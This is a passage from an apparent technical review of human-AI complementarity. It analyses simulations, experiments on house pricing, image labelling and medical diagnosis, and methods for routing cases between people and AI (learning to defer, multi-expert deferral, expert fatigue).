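The main reason to expect differences of arrangement to last longer is that a better model does not remove them. Suppose half the houses in a district have a new kitchen, which adds $40,000 to the price, and the AI's data don't record kitchens. A model that is perfect in every other respect still has to guess. To minimise its squared error, it adds $20,000 for every house and is wrong by $20,000 every time. More generally, if *Y* is the price and *X* is everything the AI knows about the house, no model can have an expected squared error below

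$$E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

This is the variation in price among houses that look identical to the AI. A person who has walked through a house can remove part of that error, however good the model becomes.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of label, since a better predictor of health-care costs would still rank patients by the wrong thing.

The 1951 report offers some historical support. On the page before their list, Fitts and colleagues suggested that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide. Pilots know about ice on the wings and how much fuel is left, so they should decide about their own flight. Controllers know the weather and traffic over a wide area, so they should plan the flow of aircraft. This rule has aged much better than the list because it doesn't depend on what machines can do.

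But arrangements can also change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described tripling the score of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. Those settings control what a model sees of its own earlier work, and evidence about a case can be just as easy to add. An estate agent who uploads photographs of the kitchens could remove most of the $20,000 error in an afternoon. The rule about the best-informed person still holds after such a change, but it may favour someone else. In 1951 Fitts and colleagues gave altitude as an example of what the pilot knows directly, but many aircraft now transmit their altitude to controllers automatically.

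Better models also give organisations a reason to change what information and objectives they give the software. A patient's history, for example, is much more worth sharing with software that can read it. Rastogi and colleagues thought it hard to encode everything a banker cares about, but a bank can now tell a language model in a sentence that it wants to keep long-standing clients. The bank still has to decide how much profit it would give up to keep them.

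On balance, the argument for the second group is stronger as a claim about who controls the differences than about how long they last. A hospital can't stop a developer from releasing a model that reads scans better than its radiologists, but it can usually decide whether the software sees the patient's history, so it has some warning before that human advantage disappears. The differences that last longest are those people have a reason to keep, as when a patient tells a doctor something but refuses to have it recorded, or the law reserves bail decisions for a judge. A lasting difference isn't necessarily useful, though. A judge who has the final say but predicts worse than the software may lower the team's accuracy for as long as the law stands.

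### Newer measures and classifications

ARC Prize uses its benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and releases a new version as AI catches up. AI took from 2019 to 2024 to catch up on ARC-AGI-1, but about six months on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation as a subject for the next version.

Even a large gap of this kind would not show what a person adds to a team, because people and AI play the games separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, so a human partner could help, but only if people do well on the levels where the model does badly. Average scores can't establish that, so researchers would need to compare people and the model level by level, as the measures of opportunity and risk do.

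*Toward Complementary Intelligence* offers a newer classification, which divides the machine side in two. "Cognitive AI" models how people perceive, learn and decide, while "machine AI" gets its performance from optimisation on large amounts of data. The article proposes four ways to connect them:

- aligning human and machine representations
- using machine AI to translate goals into cognitive AI
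- using cognitive AI to train machine AI on human-like data
- letting the two adapt to each other over time

The aim is to combine human interpretability with machine scale and precision. This approach treats similarity to people as a design choice, which suits current AI better than a fixed list of strengths does. But similarity can reduce complementarity. An AI that represents scans as radiologists do may be easier for them to understand, but it may also miss the same tumours they do.

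## Which differences lead to which kind of complementarity

Rastogi and colleagues used computer simulations to explore how two entries in their taxonomy, access to information and the objective, affect whether humans and AI should divide the cases or judge each one together. For example, when a hospital decides what its software may see, it also decides how the software and its radiologists will differ, and so perhaps whether they should divide the scans or judge each one together.

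### Different information in simulation

Every simulated case has ten features, which are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The true outcome is their sum plus random noise, also with a variance of 1:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_{10} + \varepsilon$$

*Y* could be, for example, the difference between a house's price and the average price, with features such as size, age and location. The simulated human and the simulated machine are both linear models, and each uses only some of the features. Rastogi and colleagues fitted each model to 8,000 training cases to minimize its squared error. They then computed the best weights and the two complementarity metrics on 2,000 test cases, and ran the whole procedure 200 times.

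In the paper's first experiment, the human and the machine share *z* of 10 features, and each privately sees half of the rest. As *z* rose from 0 to 8, across-instance complementarity increased and within-instance complementarity decreased. This suggests combining their judgments on each case when they know different things, and dividing the cases between them (routing) when they know nearly the same things. In one sentence, the paper recommends routing when *few* features overlap, which contradicts its own figure and caption.

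### Why the weights shift

Rastogi and colleagues fit a separate weight to each test case, using that case's true outcome. The joint policy therefore performs at least as well as both the human and the AI on every case. Because its lower loss is guaranteed, we can learn only how the weights are distributed from the simulation.

That distribution follows from the set-up. The derivation below is made here and does not appear in the paper. As in the earlier house-price example, the best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when the truth lies between the two predictions, so that their errors have opposite signs. The human's error consists of the machine's private features plus the noise, and the machine's error consists of the human's private features plus the same noise. With *k* = (10 − *z*)/2 private features each, both errors have a variance of *k* + 1. Only the noise is common to both,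 so their correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{k + 1} = \frac{1}{(10 - z)/2 + 1}$$

For two normally distributed errors with correlation *r*, the probability of opposite signs is

$$P(\text{truth lies between the predictions}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

The expected metrics and losses come from the same distribution. The table gives them for models that have learned the true coefficients. Models trained on 8,000 cases come close to this.

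| Shared features | Truth lies between | Across | Within | Loss of either party alone | Loss with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7% | 0.170 | 0.319 | 6 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 43.6% | 0.172 | 0.310 | 5 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 42.0% | 0.176 | 0.297 | 4 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 39.2% | 0.181 | 0.275 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.192 | 0.231 | 2 | 0.78 |

The shift is in the same direction as the published result, but it is modest. The two parties should blend their predictions in fewer than half of the cases even when they share no features, and still in a third of the cases when they share eight of the ten. The rise in one metric and the fall in the other are a single finding, because with a mean weight of one half, the identity between the metrics reduces to within = 1 − 4 × across.

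The last column shows how much the weights depend on hindsight. Someone who knew all ten features and the exact formula would still have an expected loss of 1, because nobody can predict the noise. With six or eight shared features, the joint policy has a loss below 1, which is possible only because its weights were chosen after the noise was known.

The gain over either party alone also shrinks as the overlap grows, from about 4.6 to 1.2. The paper's text also describes this trend in reverse.

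If the same weight had to be used for all cases and chosen in advance, the best choice would be 0.5 at every level of overlap, because the human and the AI perform equally well. The expected loss would be 3.5 with no shared features and 1.5 with eight. The team would still outperform both members, and it would gain more when they had more private information. But the within-instance metric would always be 1 and the across-instance metric 0, so the shift towards routing would disappear. Routing cases in practice requires someone to recognise who is closer to the truth before the outcome is known, and the simulation does not test whether anyone could.

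When the human and the machine share no features, the best way to combine their predictions is to add them, not average them. Suppose the human predicts from five features that a house is worth $30,000 more than average, and the machine predicts $20,000 more from its own five. These are separate reasons for a higher price, so the best estimate is $50,000 above average. Adding the predictions reduces the expected loss to 1, the lowest possible without hindsight. The framework doesn't allow this because the sum lies outside the range between the two predictions.

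The argument for combining judgments when people and software know different things is therefore sound, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. It is much stronger than the argument for routing each case to one or the other when they know the same things.

### A machine with one feature, or none

In the second experiment, the human has nine features and the machine has only the tenth. Rastogi and colleagues varied how useful that feature was by keeping its true value with probability α and replacing it with 0 otherwise. Within-instance complementarity rose linearly with α, while across-instance complementarity hardly changed. The two metrics can change independently here because the human predicts much better than the machine, so the mean weight isn't fixed at one half.

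The same reasoning about signs explains the straight line. The truth lies between the two predictions 43% of the time when the machine has access to its feature and 36% of the time when it doesn't. Raising α replaces cases of the second type with cases of the first at a steady rate.

At α = 0, the machine has no information about individual cases and predicts the average every time. The best weights still blend its prediction with the human's in 36% of cases, those where the human's estimate was on the correct side of the average but too far from it. A team can therefore get a substantial within-instance score even when the machine cannot distinguish one case from another.

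### Different objectives in simulation

For the third experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave the human and the machine different goals. The machine minimises its ordinary average squared error. The human minimises a weighted average, based on a psychological theory that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With *n* cases ordered by the size of the error, the weight on the error in position *i* is

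$$v_i = \frac{3 - 3b}{a^2 - a + 1}\left(\frac{3i^2}{n^2} - \frac{2(a+1)\,i}{n} + a\right) + 1$$

They set *a* to 0.5 and varied *b*. At *b* = 1, every weight is 1, and the human and the machine have the same goal. At *b* = 0.5, the smallest and largest errors count about double, and medium-sized errors count about half. The team's goal, *F*, combines the human's goal and the machine's.

When the human and the AI had the same goal, both metrics were around 0. When their goals differed, across-instance complementarity was relatively high and within-instance complementarity was low, so the best policy left nearly every case to either the human or the AI alone. Rastogi and colleagues found this somewhat unintuitive, since the team's goal is a blend of the two.

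A likely explanation is that the two predictions were almost identical. The noise is symmetric and unrelated to the features, so minimizing the ordinary or the reweighted error leads to the same formula, the sum of the ten features. The two fitted models then differ only because 8,000 training cases don't determine the coefficients exactly. Each coefficient's sampling error is typically around 1/√8000, or 0.011, so the predictions should differ by a few hundredths, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the predictions are 0.03 apart, the truth falls between them in only about 1.2% of cases. In the rest, both err in the same direction, so the best weight is 0 or 1.

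On this account, the simulation would show routing for any two predictors that nearly agree, regardless of why they differ. Picking the better of two predictions 0.03 apart would reduce a squared error of about 1 by roughly 0.02, and no real router could achieve even that reduction, because the noise determines which prediction is closer. The distance between the predictions would show whether this account is right, but the paper's plots include only the metrics and the improvement in *F*.

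A banker who wants to keep a client may disagree sharply with a model that maximises profit on loans. The simulation doesn't include such disagreement, so it doesn't show that a bank should route loans whenever its bankers and its model have different goals.

### A photograph the AI could not see

Hemmer and colleagues tested differences in information in an experiment with human participants. They took 15,474 houses with listing prices between $195,000 and $2,000,000 and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the price from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The dataset also had a photograph of each house, which they withheld from the AI.

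Participants recruited online valued 15 detached houses. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate with a range showing its uncertainty, and then adjusted the AI's estimate as they thought best. Hemmer and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to see the photographs as well. After removing outliers and people who had entered impossible prices, the researchers had 101 participants, 48 with photographs and 53 without.

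| Average error or gain | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative potential | $120,085 | $101,110 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Total gain over the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |

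Without photographs, the teams' lead over the AI was small and could easily have been chance. With photographs, the teams clearly beat the AI, even though people's own estimates were still much worse on average. A member who is weaker overall can therefore improve the team if they know something the other doesn't.

The photographs increased the inherent potential, which is the loss people could avoid by choosing the better of the two existing answers. People also avoided a larger share of this loss, 45% instead of 34%. At 34%, the larger potential would have produced an inherent effect of about $20,900, so roughly half of the increase to $27,860 came from the higher share.

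Hemmer and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign that people integrated the two estimates more effectively. They had thought the opposite was possible, because people who know they have extra information might ignore the AI. But people may not have become better at judging when to trust the AI. As in the simulation, private evidence probably made the person's errors less similar to the AI's, so that more often one estimate was too high and the other too low. Someone who always averaged the two estimates would then have gained more without changing their strategy.

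Always choosing the more accurate of the person's and the AI's estimates would have left an average error of $101,110, and the teams with photographs still had much larger errors. Their collaborative effect was negative overall, although on three of the 15 houses the average team estimate was more accurate than both the person's and the AI's. The experiment doesn't compare joint decisions with routing, because every participant revised every estimate.

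### An AI trained to make different mistakes

In the second experiment, the people and the AI saw the same images, so any complementarity had to come from differences in capability. Hemmer and colleagues used 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as dogs, cars and aeroplanes, and distorted them to make them hard to recognise. They trained two versions of the same neural network. The baseline version learned from the correct labels. The "complementary" version also received a person's answer for each training image, and its training rewarded it for correctly classifying images that people tend to get wrong.

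For each of 15 images, the participants gave their own label, saw the AI's label, and then gave a final answer. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 76 worked with the baseline AI and 68 with the complementary one.

| Error rate or reduction | Baseline AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.2999 | 0.2951 |
| AI alone | 0.2666 | 0.2666 |
| Team | 0.2473 | 0.1461 |
| Inherent potential | 0.0640 | 0.2480 |
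| Inherent effect | 0.0368 | 0.2196 |
| Collaborative potential | 0.2026 | 0.0186 |
| Collaborative effect | −0.0175 | −0.0990 |
| Total gain over the AI | 0.0193 | 0.1206 |

Both human-AI teams did better than either of their members alone, but the team with the complementary AI made 41% fewer errors than the team with the baseline AI. Each AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 images. People were usually wrong on the images the baseline AI got wrong, so they could correct few of its errors. When the complementary AI was wrong, people working alone were right about 93% of the time.

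They also used 89% of this potential, compared with 58% with the baseline AI. Part of the reason may be that the complementary AI's mistakes were easy to spot. It had learned to do well on images that people find hard, and most of its mistakes were on images that people find easy. Someone who sees a dog can easily reject the label "car". An AI that makes different errors from people would help less if people couldn't recognise those errors.

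The drawback appears in the collaborative effect. On average, participants corrected about 3.3 of the complementary AI's 4 errors but lost a net 1.5 of the 11 images it got right. Hemmer and colleagues had expected that seeing the AI fail on easy images might put people off its advice altogether. It did put them off to some extent, but the corrections outweighed the losses.

Hemmer and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of making different mistakes, so they picked 15 images on which the complementary AI and the baseline AI had equal error rates but made different errors. On the full test set, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the baseline AI 26.66%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a practice would gain by replacing the baseline AI with the complementary one, because in ordinary use the new AI would also make more mistakes.

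The form of teamwork is also harder to classify than in the house experiment. A person who keeps one of two labels is choosing between them, so a router could in principle have achieved most of this gain. But with a router, people would not have had to look at every image.

### Testing whether people know something a model does not

Hemmer and colleagues knew that people had private information because they supplied it. A hospital usually has only its records of what the doctors decided, what the software would have said and what happened to the patients. Comparing accuracy isn't enough to show whether the doctors know something extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example where the outcome depends on two things:

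$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1$$

The algorithm has access only to *X* and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both *X* and *U* but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds random error. The algorithm can be much more accurate, but the expert still knows something about *U* that no algorithm could extract from *X*.

If the expert has no such knowledge, then among cases with the same *X*, the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. The test, called ExpertTest, checks this in four steps:

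1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, and compute the expert's loss afterwards.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Count how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the expert was telling apart cases that look the same in the data.

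Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and pulse, to indicate who needs admission. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of patients turned out to need admission. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more of the patients who needed care.

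Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, there were 44 where the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44, which would almost never happen by chance. They may, for instance, have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might still let the score decide.

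The test shows that the knowledge exists, but not that it is very useful. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. The test also doesn't show that software couldn't have the same knowledge, since a model that also received the list of medications might match the doctors. Alur and colleagues warn that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. This could matter here because needing an urgent procedure counts as a reason for admission, and a patient already in hospital may be more likely to get one. They argue that the problem is reduced because a separate specialist decides on such procedures and because they also counted patients who were sent home and came back.

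### Finding the cases where human judgment helps

Exact pairs are rare in complicated data, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that "look the same" to a whole class of models. Let *F* now stand for that class, for example all the available X-ray models. A group *S* is indistinguishable if no model *f* in the class can predict much of the remaining variation within it:

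$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in F$$

If a person's predictions *Ŷ* are still related to the outcome within such a group, they contain something the models miss. A simple linear formula based on those predictions then beats every model in the class on that group. Its squared error is lower by at least

$$4\operatorname{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$$

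where the covariance is again taken within the group.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading models and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models reported a collapse in 148 of the patients (29.6%). The models could not distinguish between these patients, but the radiologists could. The first radiologist recognised 84.0% of the real collapses in this group and cleared 42.9% of the patients who had none.

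Sending these 148 patients to the radiologist would have gained only one correct answer. The published percentages imply that 106 of them had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. The models predicted a collapsed lung for all 148, so they were right 106 times. The radiologist was right on 89 of the collapses and 18 of the others, or 107 in all. Relying on the radiologist would have avoided 18 false alarms but missed 17 collapsed lungs, a trade that many hospitals would refuse.

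Combining the evidence works better. If we know only that all eight models reported a collapse, the best estimate of the probability of a collapse is 72% for every patient in the group. The estimate rises to 79% if the radiologist also reports one and falls to 49% if the radiologist doesn't. Using the radiologist's opinion this way lowers the average squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. This drop of 0.016 is slightly more than the 0.012 that the formula guarantees when α is 0. The radiologist's opinion therefore improves the estimates on these cases, even though the radiologist alone is hardly more accurate than the models. The method first picks out the cases where a person can help and then uses both sources on them, so it has elements of both across-instance and within-instance complementarity.

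These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information in the ordinary sense. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish an expert who has extra evidence from one who applies a rule that no model in the class can express. In Hemmer's terms, it detects both information and capability asymmetries but can't separate them. The correct labels also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour people who read X-rays as radiologists do.

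A richer class of models could make the human contribution disappear. Alur and colleagues checked this with photographs of groups who had tried an "escape room", a game in which players solve puzzles to get out. People guessed from the photograph whether the group had succeeded. A model built to extract everything shallow decision trees could learn from 33 recorded features, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of guessers. Within every band of the model's predictions, people's guesses still carried information about whether the group had succeeded. But the model used only the recorded features, and one that used the photograph itself might have left less for people to add.

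### Putting a value on the extra information

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's output by itself from its value together with what the human already knows. Better benchmark scores show that the first has risen, but a team depends on the second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the difference that a new signal *V* makes to someone who already has a set of decisions *D*:

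$$\text{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

ACIV stands for agent-complementary information value, and *R* is the average payoff of a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information. To estimate ACIV, an analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. The analyst then works out the best action under each model and compares the payoffs. In the example of the 148 patients, with squared error as the loss, the radiologist's opinion has an ACIV of about 0.016 beyond the models' unanimous answer.

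The measure works in both directions, so a hospital can use it to find out what the AI adds to its doctors and what they add to the AI. Guo and colleagues applied it to five X-ray models and radiologists' written reports, and found that the models and the reports each added information to the other. They used blood tests for heart problems as the correct answer, which avoids judging radiologists by other radiologists' opinions.

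A high information value doesn't mean that a team will use the information. In data on 5,524 people who tried to recognise deepfakes (videos falsified with AI), the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's own judgments about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges the same limit, that such methods measure what an ideal decision-maker could gain.

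Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure can be used to pick the better AI partner. They asked 421 people to value houses in Ames, Iowa, with help from one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features that people couldn't interpret because the researchers had rescaled them and renamed them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". By this measure, adding that model's predictions to people's own guesses reduced error by 4.61 percentage points, against 2.00 for the other model. Yet when people used the models, it reduced their errors by only slightly more, 6.24 points against 5.96.

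How the prediction was presented mattered more. Some participants saw a display that highlighted the features through which the model added information to human guesses. With this display, the more complementary model reduced errors by 6.94 points and the other model by 5.31. Without it, the more complementary model reduced errors by about 5.9 points, and the published averages imply a reduction of about 6.3 for the other model if the groups were of similar size. The more complementary model may therefore have had an advantage only with the display. These figures measure improvement over people's first guesses, and a team can improve on those while still doing worse than the model alone.

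## Dividing cases between the human and the AI

A better display can help people use an AI's predictions, but someone still has to look at every case. If the human and the AI divide the cases, the human only has to look at some of them, and the main difficulty is choosing which ones.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. The AI decides a case if its confidence is above a set level, and otherwise the human does. In the standard version, called rejection learning, every case the AI hands to the human carries a fixed penalty *c*, so the AI should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. With a penalty of 0.2, it decides the cases where it is at least 80% confident.

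Using a fixed cost means assuming that the human is equally good at every case. Suppose the practice's 100 scans are of three types, and the AI's confidence on each type matches its accuracy.

| Type of scan | Scans | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 46 (92%) | 40 (80%) |
| Blurred | 30 | 15 (50%) | 12 (40%) |
| Taken after surgery | 20 | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 75 | 70 |

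With a threshold of 60%, the radiologist gets the blurred scans and the team labels 72 scans correctly, three fewer than the AI alone. Blurred scans are hard for both, but the radiologist does slightly worse on them than the AI. With a threshold of 80%, the radiologist also gets the scans taken after surgery, and the team labels 76 correctly. The best division by scan type gives the radiologist only the scans taken after surgery, and the team then labels 79 correctly. No threshold can produce that division, because the AI is less confident about the blurred scans than about the scans taken after surgery.

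*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, may be unsure about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide those cases. If the doctor knows some other illness very well, the model should hand over cases of that illness even when it is fairly confident.

The better rule is to send each case to whoever is more likely to be right on it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that a team makes the fewest errors if the human decides case *x* whenever

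$$P(\text{human is right} \mid x) \ \ge\ \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely label, given all the information the software has about the case. The left-hand side is how often the human is right on cases for which the software has similar information. The human may be using evidence the software lacks, such as the patient's history, but the router can only account for it through the human's record on those similar cases. The best division of the 100 scans therefore gets 79 right, while an oracle selector would get 90.

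### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues called their method "learning to defer". Their model has two outputs for each case, a prediction and a decision *s*, which is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. The two training objectives differ in one term:

$$\text{rejection: } (1-s)\,\ell_{\text{AI}} + s\,c \qquad\qquad \text{deferral: } (1-s)\,\ell_{\text{AI}} + s\,\ell_{\text{human}}$$

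Learning to defer replaces rejection learning's fixed penalty for passing a case to the human with the human's actual loss on that case. To train such a model, engineers need past cases with both the true answer and the human's decision. Madras and colleagues prove that rejection learning is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case.

They tested the method on records of criminal defendants, with a second neural network standing in for the judge. In one test they made the simulated judge less accurate overall than the model by flipping its predictions for younger defendants 30% of the time. The best deferring systems still outperformed both the model and the simulated judge by deferring more often on older defendants, where the judge was reliable. A version that used only the model's score to decide when to defer could not adjust this way.

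However, the simulation gave the judge an unrealistic advantage by including whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which revealed the right answer for those who had. The test shows that a router can learn where a decision-maker is reliable, but it doesn't show that real judges have such useful information.

Mozannar and Sontag found a practical way to train such a system by treating "defer" as one more label. For a task with *K* labels, the network produces *K* + 1 scores, and a standard formula called softmax turns them into shares *p* that add up to 1. The software then chooses the option with the largest share. For a training case with true label *y*, the loss is

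$$L = -\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{human is right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

If the human got the case wrong, the second term disappears and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. If the human got it right, the loss falls when the network raises either the share of the true label or the share of "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares settle at

$$p_y = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 + r}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

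where *r* is the human's chance of being right. Every share has the same denominator, so choosing the largest share amounts to following the better rule. Suppose three diagnoses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the radiologist is right on 70% of such scans. The shares are about 29%, 18% and 12% for the diagnoses and 41% for "defer", so the radiologist gets the scan.

An older approach trains one model to estimate the AI's chance of being right and another to estimate the human's, and compares the two. It leads to the same rule if data and computing power are unlimited, but in practice a classifier trained alone uses some of its limited capacity on cases that the human will end up deciding. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this with simple linear models and an expert who was very good at one of two groups of cases. Training the classifier only on the cases the expert had got wrong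 made the team 6.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, than comparing separate confidence scores.

They also used real people's labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles. A typical person was right 95.2% of the time. Comparing confidence scores gave 95.1%, no better than the person alone, while the new method gave 96.3%. With the new method, the software labeled 52% of the photographs and was right on 99.2% of them. This implies that people were right on only about 93% of the rest, so the photographs the software labeled tended to be easy for people too.

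### Training the AI for the cases it will keep

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a classifier and a router together and charged the team a cost *c* for each consultation with a human. During training, the router gives the human's answer *h* a weight *q* between 0 and 1, and the classifier's answer *m* gets the rest:

$$L = \ell\big(y,\; q\,h + (1-q)\,m\big) + c\,q$$

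This is the same kind of weighted average that Rastogi and colleagues use. When *q* is close to 1, the classifier's mistakes on that case hardly affect the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the classifier will have to decide. After training, the software consults the human if *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) times the classifier's confidence. If *q* is 0.4, it consults the human when the classifier is 60% confident (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) but not when the classifier is 90% confident (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54).

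In another version, the software predicts the human's answer and estimates how much asking for it would improve the final decision. It consults the human only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost. It then combines the human's answer with its own evidence, so this version mixes routing with joint decisions.

Wilder and colleagues compared training the parts of this second version together with training them separately. On images of galaxies that volunteers had sorted into five classes, joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus consultation costs) by an average of 39% for the simplest networks but only 9% for larger ones. On 127 microscope slides of lymph nodes, which pathologists had checked for breast cancer, the average reductions were about 5% or less. With so few slides, some of those differences could be due to chance.

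Joint training changed which slides the model got wrong. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained model was right on all of it. But the jointly trained model made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost perfect, and the overall loss fell by only 2%.

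Joint training thus helps most when the model is small. Mozannar and Sontag found that it also helps when data is scarce. With only 2,000 training images, their method scored 70.1%, against 62.3% for comparing confidence scores. These advantages matter less for the large models of 2026, and a hospital that buys finished software usually can't retrain it. Researchers now often leave the AI unchanged and train only the router. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) calls this two-stage learning to defer and argues that training both at once often overlooks practical constraints.

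### Several experts, and experts who tire

Much of the work since 2025 concerns teams with more than one human or AI expert. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025), Verma and colleagues (2023) were the first to extend Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts. The extended loss has a separate "defer" option for each expert.

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard training method often became less accurate as experts were added, even though an ideal router would never get worse because it could ignore those it didn't need. The cause is the denominator in the formula for the shares, which is 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right, so it grows with each added expert. With ten radiologists who are each right 70% of the time, the denominator is 8, and the diagnoses with probabilities of 50%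 and 30% have shares of 6.25% and 3.75%. That gap is 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 12 when there was one radiologist. With limited training data, the classifier can easily get such a small difference wrong.

Liu and colleagues' remedy rewards deferral to only one expert per training case: the one the network currently scores highest among those who got the case right. The denominator is then at most 2, so the gap between the two diagnoses is at least 10 points. In a dog-breed test with simulated experts, going from 4 experts to 20 raised the standard method's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, while the new method's fell from 42.1% to 41.3%. On a dataset with real human annotators, the two methods were about equal with two annotators, but with eight, the standard method's error rate was 16.7% and the new method's was 13.4%.

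Standard training also requires every expert's answer to every training case, which is expensive if the experts are doctors. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the cost by asking only some of the experts about each case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a router. The AI lists the labels it cannot rule out, and if there is more than one, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. A scan that might show pneumonia or fluid would go to the radiologist best at distinguishing these two, even if a colleague is more accurate overall.

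Most of these methods assume that an expert's skill stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's router learns how accuracy typically changes over a session, tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, and gives the AI more of the cases when the expert tires.

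In tests with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real image annotators, the method raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a router that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern, since withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

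In a further test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of what to expect in a real hospital. They also point out that a router learns about an expert only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when the radiologist has recovered. Sending an occasional extra case would help detect recovery, but it risks an extra error.

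Experts can also be unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests routing when experts' accuracy and availability both change. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers cases where experts have too much work waiting and feedback on their answers arrives late. In such settings, the most accurate expert may not be the best choice, because sending them every difficult case could create a long queue.

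### When dividing the cases cannot help

Even a perfect router needs some cases where the human is better and others where the AI is. Donahue and colleagues state this condition formally. They divide the cases into types and give the human and the AI an average loss on each type. They assume that the team's loss on a type depends only on those two losses and lies somewhere between them. Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if either of the following holds:

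- The human's loss is the same on every type, and so is the AI's.
- One member's loss is never higher than the other's on any type.

If neither the human's loss nor the AI's varies across types of case, the team's loss on every type lies between those two losses, and so does its average. If one member is never worse than the other on any type, giving the other any influence can't reduce the team's loss and may increase it.

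Their example of a successful team, whose weights and overall result appeared earlier, has the following losses on two equally common types of patient.

| Type of patient | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor's weight | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

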